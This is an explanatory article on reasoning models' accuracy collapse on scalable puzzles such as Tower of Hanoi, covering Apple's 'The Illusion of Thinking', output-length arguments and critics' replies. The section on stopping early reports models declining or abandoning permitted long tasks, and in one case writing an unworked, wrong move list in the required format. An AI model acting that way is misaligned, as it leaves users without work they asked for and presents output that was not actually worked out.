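# Whether accuracy collapse on complex symbolic problems shows a lack of systematic reasoning in reasoning models

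## Reasoning models, scalable puzzles and what "systematic" means

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. They solve small logic puzzles nearly every time and do somewhat worse on larger versions of the same puzzles. Past a certain size, which differs between models and between puzzles, their accuracy drops to near zero, a pattern known as accuracy collapse. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) took this as evidence that the models lack generalizable reasoning. Critics attribute it to more ordinary causes, among them limits on output length, faulty test items and the accumulation of small errors. The disagreement is partly about the data and partly about what it would mean for a model to reason systematically.

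### Tokens, thinking and the output budget

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words or numbers, and produces them one at a time. After each new token is added, the network runs again on the longer text to produce the next one. A reasoning model writes working notes, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it answers, while an ordinary language model starts its answer immediately.

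The habit comes from extra training, usually reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the model attempted mathematics and coding problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Such a reward doesn't measure the quality of the notes themselves, so long notes don't prove good reasoning, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifically warns against confusing the two.

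Thinking tokens are the tokens a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and researchers count them as a measure of its effort. They take up room in the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, customers pay for thinking tokens even when they cannot see them. The output budget is the largest number of tokens a model may generate in one reply, and developers who use OpenAI models can set it. This budget covers both the thinking and the final answer, according to *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, a post on the company's forum, so a puzzle with a very long answer leaves fewer tokens for thinking.

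Writing notes lets a language model work through more consecutive steps than it can in a single pass. Current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the results of the one below, so one pass allows only a fixed number of consecutive steps, however long the problem is. Suppose a ball sits under one of five cups and someone reads out a long list of swaps. The natural way to find the ball is to follow it swap by swap, but a long enough list will take more steps than the layers allow. If the network can write down where the ball is after each swap and then read its own note, the next pass starts where the last one ended.

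Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this precise. A network's depth limits how many serial computations it can do without intermediate steps, and writing T intermediate steps raises that limit to T. They proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. They also trained transformers on tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial, such as composing a long series of permutations (the general form of the cups and swaps). Networks that had to answer directly needed many layers or failed, while networks that wrote out the steps succeeded with few layers.

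However, the number of steps has to grow with the size of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. Both results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training finds that setting. The theorems therefore remove one reason to think that a reasoning model cannot run a long procedure, but leave open whether any given model does.

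### A puzzle that grows while its rules stay fixed

To test how well a model handles longer procedures, researchers use scalable puzzles, which can be made longer without changing the rules. Each puzzle has a problem size, N, which is the number of disks, checkers, blocks or pairs. The experimenter raises N, and a simple program checks every move. Mathematics exams are poorly suited to this because their difficulty varies in uncontrolled ways and their questions may have appeared in the model's training data.

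The best-known example is Tower of Hanoi, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas presented in 1883. There are three pegs, A, B and C. N disks of different sizes start in a pile on A, the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to rebuild the pile on C. A player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk of a pile, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3 (largest), seven moves are enough:

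| Move | Disk moved | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1, from A to C | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2, from A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, from C to B | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3, from A to C | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, from B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2, from B to C | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1, from A to C | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Disk 3 can move only when both smaller disks are on the spare peg. The first three moves therefore shift the two smaller disks from A to B, the fourth moves disk 3 from A to C, and the last three shift the smaller disks from B to C. The same method works for any number of disks N, by moving the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the goal, then the N − 1 disks on top of it.

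Write M(N) for the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle with N disks. The method shows that 2M(N − 1) + 1 moves are enough. Nor can any solution be shorter. The largest disk has to move at least once; before its first move the other N − 1 disks must all have gone to a single peg, which takes at least M(N − 1) moves, and after its last move they must all come back on top of it, which takes at least M(N − 1) more. So

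M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives M(N) + 1 = 2(M(N − 1) + 1). The quantity M(N) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with every disk, so it equals 2^N and M(N) = 2^N − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million.

The method stays the same length whatever the number of disks, N. One version needs no recursion. On every other move, the smallest disk shifts one peg along in a fixed direction, which depends on whether N is odd or even. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place.

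Tower of Hanoi thus separates planning from execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. A solver who knows the method has done nearly all the planning, whether there are three disks or twenty, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves to execute. Other puzzles separate the two less neatly. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near a rival agent unless their own agent is there too. The solver has to search for a safe order of trips, so the planning takes real effort.

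### What "systematic" commits a model to

The term "systematic" goes back to a dispute about the human mind. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book might have such gaps, because they would have learned each phrase separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same claim about inference. A mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer P from "P and Q", and it would be bizarre if it could do this with three or five parts but not with two or four.

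Their target was connectionism, the theory that models the mind as a network of simple connected units, and from which today's language models descend. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, restates the challenge as a dilemma for network theories. Either they fail to explain why thought is systematic, or they explain it by building a symbolic language of thought inside the network and so offer no alternative to the symbolic theory. The behavioural part of the argument is that a system that has grasped a rule should not show arbitrary gaps in applying it, and this does not depend on which theory is right.

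In puzzles, systematic reasoning means applying one general procedure correctly to every instance it covers, regardless of size, wording or familiarity. A model that reasons this way must meet three conditions that an observer can check.

A systematic reasoner should use the same procedure at every puzzle size, which affects its moves as well as its score. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for ten disks begins with the shortest solution for nine, with pegs B and C swapped. An experimenter can therefore compare a model's nine-disk and ten-disk attempts to see whether one method could have produced both, even if each ends in a mistake.

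The procedure should still work when the puzzle's parts are renamed or its description is reworded. Labeling the disks with letters instead of numbers, or turning the puzzle into a story about crates in a warehouse, changes nothing that the solution depends on. Researchers were testing models on reworded problems well before 2025.

A model that reasons systematically should also follow a correct method when given one. If the prompt contains the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, the model's moves should match it. Its score may not improve, though, because it may already have known the algorithm.

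The commitment about size is stronger than what Fodor and Pylyshyn required. In a footnote, they exempt inferences of the same logical type that differ in complexity, for example because one has longer premises. If a mind could handle the short version and not the long one, they write, "it wouldn't be very surprising, or very interesting". They could make this exemption because they held that a limited memory can hide an unlimited ability. People struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to the demands such sentences make on limited resources rather than to a flaw in the speaker's grammar.

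The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence here is having the procedure, and performance is carrying it out without slips on a given occasion. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the behaviour actually comes. They complain that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away successes. Failures need the same care, because a model may have the ability and still fail when the test makes an irrelevant demand, when the model has too few thinking tokens, or when a cruder mechanism it also learned interferes with the general one.

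Planning and execution are parts of a task, while competence and performance are used to explain why a model fails at it. The two distinctions do not match exactly. A model that cannot tell which disk is on top of a pile, for example, fails at execution because it lacks a competence.

Anyone determined to credit a model with a procedure can blame every failure on performance rather than a lack of competence. Fodor and Pylyshyn point to a way of checking. Speakers often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which presumably help their memory and attention without adding to what they know. Similarly, if removing a constraint restores a model's score, the model already had the competence. A missing procedure becomes the better explanation if the score stays at zero after experimenters remove every constraint they can think of.

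### The inference in dispute

With these terms in place, the argument from collapse to a lack of systematic reasoning comes to this:

1. As N grows and the rules stay fixed, the model's accuracy falls to near zero.
2. A system that had the general procedure would not fail in this way.
3. Therefore the model does not have the general procedure.

Shojaee and colleagues do not present the argument in this form, and they have further evidence, including runs in which they supplied the algorithm. But they need something like premise 2 to conclude from their accuracy curves that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) state the premise outright in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Their central hypothesis is that genuine algorithmic reasoning should degrade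 gradually as problems grow, and that abrupt collapse points to heuristic pattern matching.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 is a matter of measurement. There are real disputes about how to score the answers and whether every test item had a solution, but better experiments can settle them. Premise 2 is the crux because it is a claim about how a system with the procedure would behave, which no accuracy curve can establish.

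As stated, the claim is false for any system that makes occasional slips. Suppose a solver applies the Tower of Hanoi method at every move and gets each move right with probability p = 0.99, its step accuracy. If slips are independent and a single one ruins the solution, the chance of a perfect run is p raised to the number of moves. That gives 93% for three disks, 73% for five, 8% for eight and about 3 in 100,000 for ten. The solver's horizon length, the number of steps at which its chance of an error-free run falls below one half, is 69, so it fails more often than not from seven disks upwards. On a graph this looks very much like a collapse, even though the solver uses the right procedure throughout. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula in their description of the puzzle and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their hypothesis.

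Real errors may not be independent or equally likely at every step. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report that the simple formula fits their data badly, and they derive a different one. But they too offer accumulated small errors as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning".

A defender of premise 2 can reply that having a procedure includes executing it reliably, since a pupil who gets every long multiplication wrong has not mastered long multiplication. This is partly right, and the definition of systematic reasoning does include the word "correctly". But if the definition demands flawless work at every size, no person meets it either, and a collapse shows only that language models make mistakes. The conclusion is interesting when it means that the model has no general method and solves small puzzles some other way, such as by recalling familiar solutions.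 To support that conclusion, premise 2 needs conditions. A system with the general procedure would not collapse if it had room to write the answer, it understood the task as the experimenter intended, the task had a solution, and its accuracy per step was high enough for the number of steps. With these conditions the premise is plausible, but a collapse then shows only that either the model lacks the procedure or one of the conditions failed.

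## The 2025 puzzle experiments and their results

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025 and a revised version in November. They first compared reasoning models with standard language models on mathematics tests, allowing both to use the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the two kinds of model did about equally well. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the reasoning models did better, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one.

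The 2025 exam problems might have been harder, so that longer thinking helped more, or the 2024 problems might have been in the models' training data. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 while the models scored lower, which suggests that some of the older problems were in the training data. Because exams could not show which explanation was right, the researchers turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust.

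### Four puzzles and how they grow

The 2025 experiments used four puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row of 2N + 1 squares, with one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the positions of the two colors. Checkers can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty square next to them or by jumping into it over one checker of the other color.

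These rules determine the length of a solution. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, and each pass takes one jump, so a solution contains N² jumps, which cover 2N² squares. The remaining 2N squares take one slide each. Since no checker can move backward, every solution has exactly N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1.

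In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one top block at a time, in as few moves as possible. In River Crossing, the boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs of actors and agents, and three people when there are more. The number of moves needed to solve either puzzle grows roughly in proportion to N.

| Puzzle | What N counts | Moves needed | Size at which accuracy collapses |
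|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each color | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | roughly proportional to N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to N | about 30 blocks |

The number of moves a puzzle requires does not predict the collapse from one puzzle to another. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that need about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the reason is that River Crossing examples are scarcer on the web. If so, training data still affected the results, even though they chose puzzles to avoid its influence.

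### Prompts, models and scoring

The Tower of Hanoi prompt included the rules, a worked solution for three disks and an instruction to answer with a list of moves, each naming a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. It also included an instruction to write out the complete list for any solution the model explored while thinking. A model that followed these instructions and solved the ten-disk puzzle would therefore write 1,023 moves at least twice.

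A simulator then played the moves in order and checked each one against the rules. A run failed if any move was illegal or if the moves did not reach the goal. A Tower of Hanoi solution could use more moves than necessary and still pass.

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a standard model built on the same base. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the other was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the standard model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose these models because Anthropic and DeepSeek gave access to the thinking tokens, which OpenAI hides. They also tested a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. The Claude and DeepSeek models could output up to 64,000 tokens.

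Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and the researchers filtered out replies that did not follow the requested format. A score of zero in 25 attempts suggests that success is rare but does not rule it out, since a model that solves one puzzle in ten would still score zero about 7% of the time. The number of runs behind each score seems to have varied. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk runs, which is impossible with 25 runs but would match four out of 22.

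### Three regimes and a drop in thinking tokens

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, both scored zero, although the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a larger puzzle size than the standard models' did.

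The models ranked in the same order when the researchers gave each one the same total number of tokens. A standard model writes much shorter replies, so it can make many attempts with the tokens a reasoning model uses for one. The researchers therefore compared the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With extra attempts, the standard models still failed on the largest puzzles.

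In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reports in his June 2025 essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that Claude's accuracy was under 80% with seven disks and that it solved almost no puzzles with eight. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so a solver that makes independent errors at a constant rate per move and succeeds 80% of the time with seven disks should succeed about 64% of the time with eight. If Claude's accuracy with seven disks was close to 80%, something besides the number of moves must have changed to produce such a steep fall.

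The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall near the point of collapse, even though the puzzles were getting longer and the models were well below their output limit. In the June version, the researchers reported this for all three main reasoning models, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In November they called it a common pattern across most experiments.

*The Illusion of Thinking* interprets the decline in reasoning tokens on harder puzzles as a fundamental limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning. The decline is odd for a model that follows the prompt and lists every solution it explores, because its reasoning could get shorter on a larger puzzle only if it explored fewer solutions. But the token counts alone don't show whether a model lost track of the method or cut the list short because the full list was so long.

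### What the models wrote while thinking

Shojaee and colleagues also analyzed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes. They extracted every complete solution, checked it with the simulator, and recorded where in the notes it appeared. On easy puzzles, correct solutions tended to appear early, and Claude then produced incorrect ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, the incorrect solutions came first. On the largest puzzles, the notes contained no correct solutions.

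For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers also divided the notes into segments and measured the accuracy of the solutions in each. With one to three disks, accuracy fell or fluctuated as the notes went on, and with four to seven it rose slightly. With eight or more, it stayed near zero throughout. This rules out the explanation that Claude found the right answer and then copied it out badly. It doesn't show whether Claude chose a wrong method or made a mistake while following the right one, because a single illegal move makes a solution incorrect in the notes as well as in the final answer.

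Two excerpts in the revised appendix illustrate such failures. In the first, Claude solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then repeats the solution six times. A fault in the prompt may be part of the reason. The goal description quoted in the notes omits disk 2, and the notes mention this apparent misprint more than once. At least some overthinking may therefore have been a reasonable response to an unclear question.

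The second excerpt, from River Crossing with two pairs, is stronger evidence against the model. The puzzle takes five trips. Claude rejects three legal positions as violations of the rule about rival agents, then accepts a plan whose third trip leaves an actor unprotected with a rival agent, and declares the plan correct. The prompt's example of the answer format was a valid solution for two pairs, which Claude could have copied. Neither the length of the sequence nor the output limit can explain an error on the third of five trips. The excerpt suggests that Claude had trouble applying the rule itself, although a single example does not show how common this was.

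### Where the first error falls

A run that goes wrong at move 2 gets the same accuracy score as one that goes wrong at move 250, so Shojaee and colleagues recorded where each failed run made its first illegal move. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, this was typically around move 100 of 1,023. For eight disks, the revised appendix gives around move 40 of 255 in one passage and around move 50 in another. In River Crossing with three pairs, Claude broke a rule as early as move 4 of 11.

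Reasoning models got further than standard models on average, but their results varied more. Beyond the point of collapse, standard models occasionally got further. The researchers conclude from this that a shortage of tokens or computation does not fully explain the failures.

"The Illusion of Thinking" puts more weight on another irregularity, which is that some twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi runs failed before move 50 while some ten-disk runs got past move 100. The paper argues that a model that had learned a method would fail at consistent points across sizes, and that the variation therefore shows that the models do not apply their strategies consistently.

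However, chance alone would produce such cases. A solver that gets 99% of steps right would fail within the first 50 moves of a long puzzle in about 39% of its runs and get past move 100 in about 37%. It would be easy to find a twelve-disk run that failed sooner than a ten-disk run, even though the solver used the same method for both.

The difference between eight and ten disks is harder to attribute to chance. For the same imaginary solver, the average first error would come at about move 79 in failed eight-disk runs and about move 100 in failed ten-disk runs. The eight-disk figure is lower because runs that complete all 255 moves without error count as successes and are excluded from the average. The reported gap is much wider, with the first error at move 40 or 50 for eight disks and move 100 for ten. Taken at face value, the models made fewer errors per move on the larger puzzle, at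 least early on. Neither a loss of ability as puzzles grow nor a constant error rate easily explains this. However, the published figures are approximate and based on a small number of runs.

### The authors' conclusions and the November revision

Shojaee and colleagues state firmly that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks. They are more cautious about the wider implications, writing that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They present the first-error data under the heading of open questions, along with runs in which supplying the algorithm did not improve accuracy.

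Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, went further in a message that Marcus published. Mirzadeh said the argument was that, judging by the models' notes, "their process is not logical and intelligent", not that models have limits and humans do not.

"The Illusion of Thinking" lists three limitations. The puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. Most of the closed models were accessible only through an interface that hides their internal workings. The experiments also relied on simulators that check every step, which have no equivalent in less structured subjects, so the results may not carry over. These limitations all concern how far the findings extend, while most critics challenged the inference from a collapse in accuracy to a missing ability.

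The November revision omits the Tower of Hanoi results above twelve disks, in response to the complaint that the answers were too long for the models to write. It also omits River Crossing results for six or more pairs, which critics had shown to be unsolvable with a three-person boat. The stated reason is that these sizes require a four-person boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. The revision maintains that neither cut affects the findings, because accuracy had already collapsed at seven or eight disks and at three pairs.

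That claim is correct about where the collapse begins, but the cuts do affect some of the supporting evidence. The June version illustrated the inconsistent first errors with fifteen-disk runs that failed before move 50 and eight-disk runs that got past move 100. The comparison between twelve and ten disks replaced that example.

An appendix added to "The Illusion of Thinking" answers the paper's critics. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed in new runs without random sampling, and including an algorithm in the prompt for Checker Jumping brought no meaningful improvement. The appendix defends the decision not to let the models write programs because the aim was to study reasoning, not to obtain answers.

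### Reception

Apple's researchers released the paper shortly before the company's annual developer conference, and it quickly started a public argument about whether reasoning models reason at all. According to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025), some critics objected to the framing and to the lack of a comparison with humans. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, said the conclusions were "being vastly overstated". The software developer Simon Willison thought the paper had received far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

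Other critics challenged the experiments. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, praised the study's rigor but argued that flaws in the experimental setup undermined its conclusion. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the most widely shared rebuttal, blamed the collapse on output limits and impossible puzzles. It listed Anthropic's model Claude as a co-author. Marcus noted in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that it contained mathematical errors and that its human author had later admitted it started as a joke. Its origin doesn't affect whether its objections were sound, though, and Apple's researchers later removed data to which it had objected.

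Marcus was the paper's most prominent defender. In his first essay, which by his count drew well over 150,000 readers, he called the results "pretty devastating" for language models. He saw them as confirming an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalize well to cases that resemble their training data but badly to other cases. He conceded in the same essay that many people also make mistakes on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

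He responded to this and six other objections in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He answered the comparison with humans by saying that people built computers to do long calculations without errors, and that a machine with general intelligence should do at least as well as a calculator. He accepted that some of the longest answers would not fit within the output limits and that the paper should have addressed this. But the models already failed with eight disks, which takes only 255 moves to solve. He dismissed the complaint about an intern leading the work as a personal attack, and pointed out that the intern shared the lead with a researcher who holds a doctorate.

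Marcus argued that even if a larger model did better, users still could not know in advance at what size it would fail. He said that if a model could solve the puzzle by writing a program, that supported his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He admitted that four puzzles were not many and that none was likely to be perfect, but thought their results agreed with dozens of earlier studies. He told those who called the finding old news that people were at last paying attention.

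Marcus's point about eight disks is a good one, and any explanation based on output limits has to account for it. His reply about humans is less helpful here because it shifts the question to reliability. A calculator that makes mistakes is a poor calculator, whatever the cause. The reply therefore supports his warning that language models cannot be trusted to run long algorithms, but it does not show that they lack a general procedure.

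A year later, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" and attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The article gives no new puzzle results to support this, and Apple did not make its researchers available for interviews.

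Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who had reported similar failures in OpenAI's earlier model o1, interpreted the results differently. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple's researchers had exposed an "inference horizon", a training-dependent limit on how many steps a model can follow. Newer models can follow more steps, he said, but most of the time they probably still do not learn the underlying algorithm. If so, they should still collapse, but on larger puzzles. A model that knew the algorithm but made occasional slips would do the same.

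## Output limits and stopping early

The simplest explanation for the collapse is that the models reached their output limit. A Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so at some size the list of moves no longer fits in a reply. A related explanation is that the list would have fit, but the models stopped partway through or declined to write it. In either case, accuracy would fall to zero even if the model had learned the procedure.

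### How long the answers are

A Tower of Hanoi move in the format Apple's prompt required, such as "[1, 0, 2]", takes about ten tokens, including brackets and commas. This figure comes from a replication by the X user Lisan al Gaib, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. At that rate, a solution for N disks takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Tokens available per move in a 64,000-token budget |
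|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 504 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 251 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 63 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 16 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 8 |

The list of moves first exceeds the output limit at thirteen disks, but the accuracy of Claude and DeepSeek-R1 was already close to zero at eight or nine. A model that also wrote the full list while thinking, as the prompt required, would first exceed the limit at twelve disks.

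A careful solver might also write down the position of the disks after every move. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, argued that many of the puzzles needed far more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning. He was right about the largest puzzles in the June version of Apple's paper, since just writing out the answer for fifteen disks takes more than 300,000 tokens. But with eight disks, a model could spend about 250 tokens on each move, enough to write out the position several times. If the models had needed more than that, their replies would have reached the limit, but most stayed well below it.

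Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the experiment with up to eight disks and a limit of only 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed, and no reply reached the limit.

### The comment's mistaken formula

Output limits became the best-known objection to Apple's paper largely because of the comment that listed Claude as a co-author. In its first version, Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, assumed that a model had to repeat the full sequence of moves at every step. At five tokens per move, this gave

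T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C,

where T is the number of tokens and C is a constant. They concluded that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 would run out of room after seven or eight disks and o3-mini after eight, which is about where accuracy collapsed.

Apple's prompt asked for the list once in the answer, not once per move, so the length grows in proportion to the number of moves, not its square. The formula also conflicts with the results. It gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks, more than Claude or DeepSeek-R1 could write, yet the models solved more than half of the puzzles of roughly that length. Solving the formula for N gives six disks for a budget of 64,000 tokens and seven for 100,000, which doesn't match the limits in the comment.

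A corrected version of the comment uses ten tokens per move, puts the limit at twelve or thirteen disks, and acknowledges that the collapse comes well before that. The length calculation is therefore an objection only to the largest puzzles, which Apple's researchers later removed. In October 2025, Su and colleagues repeated the original formula but dropped the square root when they solved it for N. Their version gives a limit of thirteen disks, but they reported seven or eight.

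The human author, Alex Lawsen, worked at the funding organization Open Philanthropy. RCR Wireless had attributed the comment to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back* and had to correct the article. Lawsen later wrote about the joke in a blog post, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, and, according to The Decoder, described the comment's spread as "kind of scary". Lawsen had intended it as "obvious satire", but it was apparently hard to tell from real work. In a passage quoted in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025), a researcher told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality.

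Some readers still thought the objections were sound. Shin (2025), whose journal club had discussed the comment as Anthropic research, wrote in a correction that the satire worked because it raised legitimate concerns about method. Its complaint about unsolvable River Crossing puzzles was legitimate, but the best-known form of its argument from output length was wrong.

### Declining to write the list

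The comment also made the weaker claim that models stop before they reach any limit. It quoted a model's reply from Lisan al Gaib's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Others who reran the puzzle saw similar behavior. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle. The model recalled that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked for a shortcut but did not find one. With fewer disks, it wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be and then worked through the moves.

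Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, reports different behavior in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens and gave the correct algorithm. It still produced a list of moves in the required format, but without working them out, and the list was wrong. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, often refused to attempt the list.

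Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes long before the end. This is a good answer to the claim that models ran out of room, and it also counts against the idea that they mostly stopped partway through a correct list, because such a list contains no illegal move. But it doesn't rule out what Chan saw. A model may list moves without tracking the disks because the full task is long, and it will then make mistakes early. Refusals may not appear in Apple's data, since the researchers filtered out replies that lacked a list in the right format.

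A change of this kind could explain why Claude's accuracy fell so steeply between seven and eight disks. Lisan al Gaib reported that Claude stopped reasoning through individual steps above about seven disks, which would fit this explanation, but Chan put the change at nine, and neither gives counts.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to twelve disks and used a panel of language models to look for statements such as "exceeds my capacity" in the reasoning. They then divided the failures into those where the model abandoned the task with such a statement and those where it attempted a solution and got it wrong.

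| Model | Failures where the model gave up | Failures where it tried and made errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Apple's researchers studied the two models at the top most closely, and on the hardest problems these models stopped early nearly every time. This is the best evidence that stopping early contributed to the 2025 results. It does not show that the models would have succeeded if they had continued, and the other four models mostly did continue but still failed.

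Igbinedion and colleagues call the behavior "context anxiety" and attribute it partly to poor estimates of length. Models that made such statements overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the other models underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for the estimates after the model had finished its reply, so the figures cannot show that a bad forecast caused it to stop.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

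If long answers cause the collapse, asking for short ones should prevent it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model the current position, asked for a small, fixed number of moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The success rate dropped as they added disks, and from about eight disks the model consistently failed.

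They conclude that output limits are not the whole explanation. That seems right, because no single reply in this experiment had to be long. The remaining cause is less clear from the result. An eight-disk solution still takes at least 255 moves, so small errors can accumulate across requests as they do within one reply. Each request also puts the model in the middle of a solution, where it has to work out the next move instead of continuing a pattern it has already begun.

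The size of the effect is also uncertain. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about 6% of the time. The researchers compared Gemini's scores with scores for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 that they estimated from Apple's graphs. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show whether the shorter requests helped or hurt Gemini.

In a second version, two copies of the model took turns, sharing a memory and inferring the current position from each other's latest moves. The pair began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials it made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without reaching the goal. A tendency to avoid long lists cannot explain this, since the two copies together wrote far more than a solution required.

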